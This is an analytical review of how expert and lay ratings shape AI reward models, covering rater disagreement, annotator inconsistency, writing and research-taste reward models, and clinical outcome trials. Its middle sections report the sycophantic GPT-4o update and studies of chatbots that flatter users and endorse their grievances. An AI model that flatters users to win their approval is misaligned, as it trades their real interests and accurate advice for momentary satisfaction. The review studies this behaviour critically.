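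Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that more calibration would not remove it. The interviews make this plausible for disclaimers. The evidence is weaker for the other factors because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so we can't tell whether their scores reflect a stable outlook or inconsistency. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high scores for harm as meaning more harm, so it is unclear whether Expert C thought the answers unusually dangerous or unusually safe.

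The figures may also exaggerate the difficulty for reward models. This version of the ICC counts differences in leniency as disagreement. If C had scored every answer one point below A, the ICC would have fallen, but the two would still have chosen the same winner in every comparison, and nearly all developers train on comparisons. A's scores averaged 4.19 and C's averaged 3.64. A steady difference in strictness can also push alpha below zero, so a negative alpha doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked answers in opposite orders. On boundaries, C scored 2 on 96% of the answers that A scored 4 and on 89% of the others, so C's scores on that factor would hardly have favoured any answer over another.

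### When clinicians do agree

Other clinicians have agreed much more closely on the same subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were suicidal. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating 75% of the time.

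The rubric probably explains much of the difference. Clinicians worked through 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot named a crisis service open at all hours, instead of scoring "boundaries" from 1 to 5. But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the rubric. They trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues kept their own calibration short because long discussion can make experts conform to one another, so that their agreement no longer reflects independent judgement.

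Two smaller checks also found good agreement on concrete questions. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists sorted 20 online posts into four levels of suicide risk and never differed by more than one level. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians reviewed chatbots' conversations with simulated teenagers, with three clinicians assigned to each conversation. At least two of the three agreed on 612 of 658 judgements, but most of these were about whether a safety criterion applied at all, and two out of three people will often agree by chance.

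Experts agree more when they use a specific rubric, partly because they are answering an easier question. Expert A and Expert C could agree perfectly on whether an answer contains the words "I'm an AI" and still disagree about whether those words help a frightened person. Whoever wrote the rubric has already decided whether the words help, so the raters' agreement is not evidence about that. Even with Bentley's rubric, the most common disagreement between two clinicians was "best practice" versus "high potential for harm".

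### What physicians disagreed about in HealthBench

A larger body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with criteria for grading the replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

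The physicians agreed 77.5% of the time, but because they said yes 77% of the time, they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.36. This is well above chance but still far from full agreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to explain the variation. Unlike among the psychiatrists, differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in judgements. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The unexplained 81.8% includes both disagreement and real differences between replies that both physicians noticed, because the model had no term for the quality of the individual reply. The 22.5% disagreement rate implies that roughly 62% of the total variance, still the largest part, lies between physicians judging the same case (half of 0.225, divided by the total variance of 0.181).

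The analysts could explain very little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No pair of medical specialties differed reliably, and physicians judging their own specialty didn't disagree less, although the analysts had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. A model given numerical summaries of the full text predicted disagreement no better than chance. Physicians split more often over mediocre replies than over very good or very bad ones, but this is partly a matter of arithmetic, since few physicians can disagree about a reply that nearly everyone passes.

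A separate panel of physicians had marked some conversations as lacking information and others as medically uncertain even with all the facts. Disagreement was 28.0% where information was missing, 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. So medical uncertainty alone made almost no difference, but physicians disagreed about twice as often when they didn't know enough about the patient. The likely reason, which Expert B gave in the psychiatrists' study, is that each rater has to imagine the person receiving the answer and may imagine someone different.

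Adding a sentence about the patient would be a fairly easy way to settle some of this disagreement. Two doctors may disagree about a dose only because one pictures a healthy 25-year-old and the other a pregnant woman. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would probably remain. Some may come from doctors being inconsistent in their own judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at biopsies they had earlier classed as borderline, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. HealthBench includes no repeat judgements, so nobody can tell how much of its disagreement comes from this inconsistency.

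### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets where the same person had rated similar or identical items more than once. The raters were general annotators, not domain experts. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version of the same request.

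They classified 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. In 25 cases, they judged that the person probably had no real preference to report. In 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stood out at the time.

In the dataset about harm, such errors skewed the ratings instead of mostly cancelling out, as random errors would. The more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. A developer's rule for excluding raters can therefore change what a reward model learns about safety, even unintentionally.

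These results don't show that the filtered labels are better. Someone who rates everything near 100 will look consistent because their scores have little room to vary, which could explain some of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency can't establish validity, since a person may misread "helpful" the same way every time. They also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their results are best read as a reason to ask experts to re-rate a few answers, which most of the projects described here never did.

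### A reward model trained on writers' edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their *Writing Quality Reward Models* on about 1,000 of the 1,282 paragraphs that professional writers had edited for them. Each model was trained on comparisons of the paragraphs before and after editing, on quality scores, or on both. On 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, the best model agreed with the human judgement an average of 74.3% of the time. GPT-4o, with no special training, agreed 40.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, largely because it tended to choose AI writing over human writing.

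Accuracy varied widely between datasets. The best model was right on 99.8% of pairs in a dataset that compared human writing with AI imitations. A commercial AI detector, which isn't designed to judge quality, got 100% on the same pairs. A model trained on "before" and "after" versions of AI text may have learned partly to recognise AI text. Without the dataset of AI imitations, the best model's average falls to about 68%. It scored 67.3% when people wrote both passages, and 51.0% on pairs judged by the public rather than experts.

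High accuracy can come from the wrong cue in other fields too. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), judges that ignore the quality in question can reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

In a harder test on new text, the team had AI models draft 100 short pieces and revise each one 20 times, and the reward model picked the best revision. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a random revision and the chosen one. The chosen revision had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Overall, the writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time. Individual writers agreed with it 55% of the time when its scores for two versions differed by less than half a point on its ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when the gap was more than three points.

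Whether 66% is good depends on how often the writers agreed with each other. Suppose three in four writers prefer the same version in every pair. Two writers picked at random will then agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a model that always predicts the majority's choice will agree with a random writer 75% of the time. No model could do better without information about which writer was choosing. So a reward model can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, much as the statistical models of clinicians that Kahneman and Klein describe outperformed the clinicians.

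In a later version, the developers supplied some of the scores that stood for expert judgement. They added 100 paragraphs by five prize-winning authors, each labelled 10 out of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each labelled 7.5. No writer had scored these paragraphs individually. The model later gave passages by prize-winning authors a median score of 8.9, which shows that it had learned to recognise something about such prose, but the developers' labelling relied on the assumption that prizes go to better writing.

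### Models of one researcher's taste

If experts disagree because they hold different principles, a developer could train a separate reward model for each of them. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) did this for research ideas. Two PhD researchers and three AI models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. The researchers simply scored how much they liked each idea, from −2 to 2. The team trained one reward model on each rater's scores and tested it on requests it hadn't trained on.

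The reward model trained on the first researcher's ratings ordered 76.6% of that researcher's pairs correctly, and the second researcher's model ordered 80.0% correctly. These are good results for something as personal as taste in research. Using the other researcher's model lowered the figures to 74.7% and 74.6%, so most of what each model had learned was common to both researchers, and personal taste added about 2 points for the first and 5 for the second. AI ratings predicted the researchers' judgements much less well. A reward model trained on one AI's ratings ordered only 45.8% of the second researcher's pairs correctly, though it also received different background material, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

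The accuracies are probably a little too high. They leave out pairs that the researcher rated equally, and the team used the same 80 requests to choose the best version of each model and to report its score. Neither researcher rated the ideas a second time, so nobody knows how close 80% is to the best possible result.

Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small policy to write ideas. In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much older general model, the first researcher preferred the personal policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second in 17 of 30. If the researchers had no preference, results at least this good would happen about 10% and 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence. The three AI raters usually preferred the policy trained on their own taste to policies trained on each other's, but the team didn't run that test with the two researchers.

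The experiment also measured how much personal taste contributed. The full reward combined the taste score with a second AI's checks on whether ideas were new, feasible and faithful to earlier research. With one of the AI raters as judge, the full system beat a version without the taste score in 51 of 76 comparisons, and a version without the quality checks in 69 of 76. For this AI rater, at least, optimising only for its predicted taste produced ideas that it judged worse than the full system's.

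### Criteria that experts cannot put into words

Training on a rubric depends on experts being able to write down what they look for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals based on patents. The specialists filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria and reasons for particular scores. The team then tried to reproduce each specialist's scores with a small AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting it with a few examples and some or all of this information.

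Compared with using only a specialist's background, adding their stated criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine specialists, by as much as 13 percentage points, and more accurate for one. Adding their reasoning as well also left it less accurate for seven. Lin and colleagues suggest that the specialists, who filled in the questionnaire after scoring, may have been rationalising, and that much of expert judgement is tacit. A person can recognise a promising business, for example, without being able to say why.

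The specialists also changed their minds. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they aren't a reliable estimate of how often experts change their minds.

This is only suggestive evidence against relying on rubrics. The model was small and dated, and the team tried only one way of inserting the criteria. The model's accuracy at predicting innovativeness scores averaged 4.1%, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with fewer than 24 points. A result that bad suggests a systematic fault in the model as well as tacit knowledge in the experts. Accuracy was around 36% for technical validity, which a reader can judge more directly from the proposal.

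If Lin and colleagues are right, rubrics will work best for qualities that experts can point to in the text and worst for the judgement the experts were hired for. A doctor can write the rubric point "recommends no more than the safe dose", and another doctor or an AI can check it. Knowing when to stop explaining is much harder to turn into points. Comparisons and edits avoid this difficulty because the expert only has to show a preference, but then nobody can be sure which qualities the reward model has learned to reward.

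### What averaging disagreement teaches a reward model

Jafari and colleagues argue that developers should preserve disagreement among experts instead of averaging their scores, mainly because the averages correspond to no expert's actual judgement. They propose asking experts to state their outlook before rating, recording which outlook each score came from, and treating strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs human attention.

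An average can be accurate even when it matches no individual judgement. If three people guess the weight of an ox, the average may be closer than any of their guesses. Averaging goes wrong when a compromise is worse than either original. Two doctors may each have a good treatment plan for the same infection, but following half of one plan and then half of the other would be dangerous. Averages also hide the difference between disputed and mediocre answers. A reply that one psychiatrist scores 5 and another scores 1 gets the same average as a reply that both score 3.

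A reward model trained on comparisons retains some information about how much experts disagree, but training the policy can erase it. Suppose 60% of therapists prefer a reply that urges a grieving man to get counselling, and 40% prefer one that only comforts him. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first reply's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the policy starts out equally likely to produce either reply, the standard training objective moves the odds to e^(0.41/β) to 1 in favour of counselling, where β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting policy. At β = 1, the policy produces the counselling reply 60% of the time, matching the share of therapists who prefer it. At β = 0.1, it does so about 98% of the time, so the man will almost never see the reply that 40% of therapists preferred, even though the reward model captured their preferences accurately.

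Discarding disputed answers can also discard useful guidance. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a method for training with two AI judges. If they strongly disagree about an answer, it gets the average reward of the other answers in its group, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. This is sensible if the disagreement is noise. But applied to the three psychiatrists' ratings, the method would remove the most guidance about hallucinations and suicide, where users most need the policy to be well trained.

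Whether disagreement is worth keeping depends on what caused it. If someone rates the same greeting 10 and then 100, we learn nothing about their values from the difference, and there is no reason to keep both scores. If experts disagree because they lack facts about the user, they need a better description of the user. A stable difference of outlook, like the one between Expert A and Expert C over disclaimers, is worth keeping, and *TIGER* suggests that a developer with enough ratings from each expert could model it. Re-rating a sample of answers would help to tell these cases apart.

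If a developer keeps the experts' outlooks separate, someone must still choose which one to apply when a user writes in. A developer that averages the ratings also makes a choice, because the average depends on which experts it hired. Its reward model then learns to predict how that particular panel would rate an answer. Even if its predictions are very accurate, they don't show whether Expert A's standard or Expert C's does users more good.

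## Where experts and users approve of different answers

ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so OpenAI can collect its users' approval almost for free. Paying doctors or writers to rate answers makes sense only if they sometimes prefer different answers than users do. When they do, the experts may have a better idea of what benefits users, or they may have different tastes.

Expert approval is evidence of benefit only if experts approve more often of answers that help than of answers that don't. This also holds among answers that users already like. Suppose users like 80 answers, of which 60 help them, and experts approve of 45 of those 60 and 15 of the other 20. The experts reject 20 answers that users liked, but the chance that an answer helps is 75% whether or not experts approve of it. Experts can therefore disagree with users often without giving a developer any information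 about which answers help.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*: its answers flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Its answers also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

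OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later admitted was "the wrong call".

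The episode is good evidence that training on users' immediate approval can encourage flattery, but only weak evidence that experts can recognise the harm. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who knew its Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. They weren't psychologists or doctors, and they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. We also don't know how often testers have had similar misgivings about updates that turned out to be fine.

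OpenAI, in an earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight. That should help when users come to regret what they did, such as sending a furious resignation letter that the chatbot had praised. But long-term satisfaction is still approval, and a person who never learns that the advice was bad may stay satisfied with it.

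### What flattery does to people who like it

Flattery is a useful test case because users could easily approve of it without benefiting from it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI. For half of them, the AI affirmed what they had done, and for the other half it disapproved. People who got the affirming AI rated the quality of its answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also about one point more certain that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

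The experiment had no neutral AI, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval, so the difference could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Nobody established who had been right in these conflicts, and a woman who stops apologising to a bullying brother may be better off. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this problem in two other experiments, which used dilemmas from an online forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects there were larger, but participants only imagined themselves in the situation.

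*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and followed them for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters on which flattery could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Compared with the neutral group, participants with the flattering AI found it more helpful and more understanding, and felt better after talking to it, but were less satisfied with their real-world social contact (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70).

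In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

This is the best evidence so far that people can prefer an AI that serves them slightly worse. But the harm, lower social satisfaction, is small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in emotional well-being, time spent with other people or intellectual humility. A hedonist would also have to weigh the lower social satisfaction against the better mood after each of the 12 conversations.

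Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that flattering advice can still help. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how much tax someone owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more flattering, or decided alone.

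The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think people had learned to expect some flattery and allowed for it. The more flattering version reduced disagreement less, and participants rated it as less useful and less enjoyable.

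The two results are compatible. People may want more sympathy over a quarrel than over a tax calculation. They may also like some flattery but dislike a larger amount. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one whose affirming language they had removed, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences to predict the result. Of these, 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart, but it did the opposite. Senior researchers were about as likely to expect this as junior ones, and computer scientists as likely as economists.

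An expert rater makes a similar prediction when marking an answer down for being too agreeable. Raters may do better than the researchers, because they see the particular answer, while the researchers had to guess an average across 30 tasks. But the survey is a good reason to doubt that expertise in a subject makes someone good at predicting how flattery affects users. It is much less reason to doubt a pharmacist who marks an answer down for giving a wrong dose, because pharmacists can draw on tests of what the drug does.

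### Whether lay raters notice endorsement

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister forgot her birthday out of selfishness. The chatbot can soothe her by saying that this must have hurt, reframe the event by suggesting that the sister may have had a terrible week, or endorse her view by agreeing that the sister is selfish. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured these three behaviours in GPT-5.6's replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other AI models scored 8,930 of the answers.

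Both the friend and the therapist were more soothing than the default. The friend endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more. The friend was the most likely to agree that the sister was selfish, though all three might sound kind.

Two raters from a university counselling programme checked 60 of the answers for the same behaviours, and 94 lay people judged a set of 90 that included them. Both trained raters found an endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of lay raters noticed it in only 18 of those. Lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the default scored 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. Training a reward model on those helpfulness ratings would do little to make it score the therapist above the friend.

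This looks like a case where experts see something that users miss, but the evidence is thinner than it seems. The trained raters agreed only modestly about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The 60% figure also uses only the endorsements that both of them found, so neither could possibly have missed one. A third counsellor might have missed plenty. When Chi and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, lay and trained raters agreed about endorsement at 0.41, almost exactly as well as the two trained raters agreed with each other. (Averages tend to agree better than individual scores do, so this comparison favours the lay raters.)

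The trained raters also recorded only what each answer did, not which was more helpful, so the experiment doesn't show whether they preferred the therapist's answers. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since someone whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that they are right to be angry. The lay raters were reading replies to strangers' problems, so neither group's judgements show how the answers would have affected the people who wrote the posts.

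Some users notice endorsement, and they disagree about whether it is bad. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users' posts about ChatGPT. Some users warned that constant validation can make people feel justified in cutting others off. Other users valued the chatbot as accessible emotional support.

Developers could find out why the two groups disagree by showing lay raters what the counsellors found and asking them to rate the answers again. If the lay raters changed their ratings, they had probably overlooked something that matters to them, much as Lonnie would stop wanting milk once he knew he was dehydrated. The counsellors' verdict would then be closer to the users' own informed judgement. If the ratings stayed the same, the two groups probably care about different things, and the counsellors' training would not by itself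 make their priorities the right ones.

### When therapists and lay people agree

Experts and lay people sometimes agree about emotional support. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took real questions from a website where licensed therapists answer the public, and had ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama answer them too. 150 lay users and 23 licensed therapists then rated the replies without being told who or what had written them. Both groups rated the AI replies as clearer, more supportive and more respectful than the therapists' replies. The therapists who rated the replies also found the AI ones more professionally acceptable, but with only 23 therapists, many of the differences in their ratings would not remain significant after a strict statistical correction.

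For a developer choosing between these two sources of replies, the therapists' ratings would have added little to the cheaper lay ratings. But the agreement between the two groups is limited evidence of quality, because the AI replies were longer and more positive in tone, and both groups may have rewarded those traits. Wang and colleagues caution that the ratings do not measure therapeutic effect and that a poorly rated reply might do more good.

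Neither group treated its ratings as a reason to replace therapists. About three-quarters of the lay users said they would rather get help from a human therapist than an AI, and 70% of the therapists were extremely unlikely to recommend AI for the kind of advice patients get in therapy. The therapists may have been protecting their profession, but they may also have been considering things a single reply can't show, such as whether anyone would notice if the patient got worse.

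### Good writing for whom?

Experts and general readers have made opposite choices between human and AI literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), three AI models and 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better-written passage from pairs of one human and one AI text, without knowing which was which.

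At first the AI models had only instructions and sample passages to work from. The odds ratio for preferring the AI text was 0.13 among the trained readers and 1.82 among the general readers. This ratio compares the AI text's odds of winning with the human text's odds. If readers choose the AI text with probability p, it equals

(p / (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − p) / p).

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained readers chose the AI text about 27% of the time, and 1.82 means that general readers chose it about 57% of the time. So a reward model trained on the experts' choices, like the Writing Quality Reward Models described earlier, would penalise prose that a model trained on the general readers' choices would reward.

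The team then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. Experts now preferred the AI text, reversing their earlier preference, and general readers preferred it more strongly than before. Experts chose it 58% of the time (odds ratio 1.87) and general readers 70% of the time (odds ratio 5.42).

This is a good argument for consulting experts. Both groups liked the prose more after the extra training, but the experts had been much clearer beforehand that something was wrong. Clichés seem to have been part of the problem, since they accounted for some of the experts' dislike of text that detection software could identify as AI-written. General readers had tolerated the earlier prose but seem to have welcomed the improvement. In cases like this, an expert can point a developer towards answers that users will also prefer once they see them.

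The experts were not necessarily right where the two groups still differ. Trained readers agreed moderately with one another about the quality of the first set of texts (kappa 0.41), while general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08). Some general readers may have been careless, but they may also have differed in ways that Hume thought no standard of taste can settle.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue for this second explanation. They used the ratings of 101 readers across 1,471 stories to estimate which features of a text each reader cared about. The readers fell into two groups. One, mainly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mainly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, variety of expression and changes in feeling. However, the experts and lay readers mostly came from separate earlier projects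 with different stories and questionnaires, which could account for some of the difference.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) avoids that problem because 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers judged the same texts. Asked to explain their choices, the lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and syntax. The writers gave more detailed reasons, so they probably noticed more, but that doesn't settle how to weigh clarity against voice.

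Whether general or trained readers are better judges of benefit depends on what the user wants the writing for. A man who needs a eulogy that will comfort his relatives should probably trust the general readers, because they resemble his audience. Hume's advice to judge a speech from the position of its intended listeners supports this. An applicant to a creative-writing programme should trust the trained readers, because people like them will decide whether she gets in, even if their taste is no better than anyone else's. For someone reading alone for pleasure, the answer depends on the theory of benefit, as it did for the poem on the train. Readers in the experiment picked the passage they thought was better written, but the experiment didn't measure how either passage affected them.

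Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them that they had sometimes preferred AI text. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing. Some questioned the criteria they had used, and others decided that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. Some readers also care about this and would enjoy a story less if they knew an AI had written it, but a rater who doesn't know who wrote the text can't take this into account.

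### What students do with a tutor's advice

In tutoring, experts should be better judges than students of what helps, because students come to learn and teachers know more about how people learn. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,235 pieces of code from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's code failed a test, an AI tutor wrote feedback, which the student could rate for helpfulness.

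The researchers compared two ways of predicting those ratings. The first used pedagogical quality, which another AI scored against a rubric from education research. The rubric included criteria such as whether the tutor located the mistake, offered guidance and avoided revealing the answer. The second used what students did next, measured by how much of the feedback they acted on and how much of that they applied correctly.

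Niousha and colleagues found that students' use of the feedback predicted perceived helpfulness more consistently than its pedagogical quality did. Both measures of use had a clear positive link to the ratings, while of the rubric's criteria, only offering guidance did. But neither approach predicted much. Pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a constant guess, was 0.0047 for use and 0.0048 for pedagogical quality. The rating scale may also have favoured use, because its top option, "helpful, all fixed", included working code in the definition of helpful. So the results don't show that students' behaviour is a much better guide to their approval than a teacher's criteria.

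The two measures clearly conflicted when a tutor gave the answer away. Students then applied more of the advice correctly: 68% against 51% with the first of two tutors, and 79% against 53% with the second. Niousha and colleagues suspect that the students were copying. The rubric penalises such feedback, and is probably the better guide here to what benefits students, since they do homework to learn. Students rated such feedback only slightly higher, and the difference could easily be chance.

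The comparison between the two tutors is more encouraging. The second tutor used a list of common misconceptions written by instructors. It gave the answer away in under 1% of its messages, compared with about 6% for the first, and scored higher on most of the rubric. Students acted on more of its advice and rated it as more helpful. The tutors served different classes a year apart, so the students may have differed, and the course data don't show whether either class learned more. But if the improvement is real, it came from instructors explaining how beginners go wrong before the tutor wrote anything. A developer that pays instructors only to choose between finished answers would not get those explanations.

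## Whether answers experts rate highly leave people better off

Testing whether highly rated answers benefit users requires also measuring what happens after the rating, such as whether patients recovered or whether students could later solve a problem alone. Few studies of AI have collected both expert judgements and outcomes like these. The best ones concern medicine and tutoring, where researchers have accepted ways of measuring outcomes, but there is no equivalent test for something like a eulogy.

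### Surrogate measures and how they fail

Until someone measures whether an answer helped the user, an expert rating is a surrogate for that outcome. Medicine has long used surrogates, and its best-known failure with them involved heart-attack survivors. In the 1980s, doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, reasonably assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

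The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. Researchers first gave patients the drugs and selected those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to stay on their drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

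The doctors were right that extra beats were a warning sign and that the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythm disturbances, and counting extra beats didn't reveal this.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to avoid such failures. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome. The surrogate must respond to the treatment and predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

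P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once you know a patient's surrogate, you learn nothing more about their outcome from knowing which treatment they had. CAST's surrogate failed because a patient was in more danger if a drug had suppressed their extra heartbeats than if they had few without it.

For expert ratings, Z could be the choice between two AI models, S the rating of an answer, and T what happens to the user. Prentice's criterion then requires that answers rated 5 help users equally on average, whichever model wrote them. If one model's answers are rated 5 for correct doses and the other's for a reassuring manner, the ratings fail the criterion, even if each model's higher-rated answers help users more than its lower-rated ones.

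Few surrogates meet this standard perfectly. A weaker test is whether, across many treatments, those that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. Lower blood pressure does well on this test, which is why doctors still trust it. Applying the test to chatbots would require several models, expert ratings of each, and outcomes for the people who used them.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

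Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In 2025 Penda gave about half of its officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

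*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the AI tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether they contained an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29), but with thousands of visits the difference between the groups was still clear.

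The results for patients were much less clear. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That is about 12% lower, close to the reduction in treatment errors, but the difference was not statistically significant and about 60% of the outcome data were missing.

The published figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. Yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone were feeling better eight days later. The physicians may have been too strict, or many of the errors may do harm that patients can't feel within eight days. For example, an unnecessary antibiotic contributes to resistance, and untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke ten years later. Many people who go to a clinic with a cough or a fever also recover whatever the officer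 prescribes.

This makes any benefit hard to detect. The tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If one in 14 of those errors would have kept the patient ill, preventing them would help 5 patients in every 1,000. That would be well worth having, but a study would need very many patients to distinguish it from chance.

The same clinics then took part in a randomised trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits and again preferred those from the AI group. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high in that group for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

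The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But after adjusting for clinic and officer, the team estimated that the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

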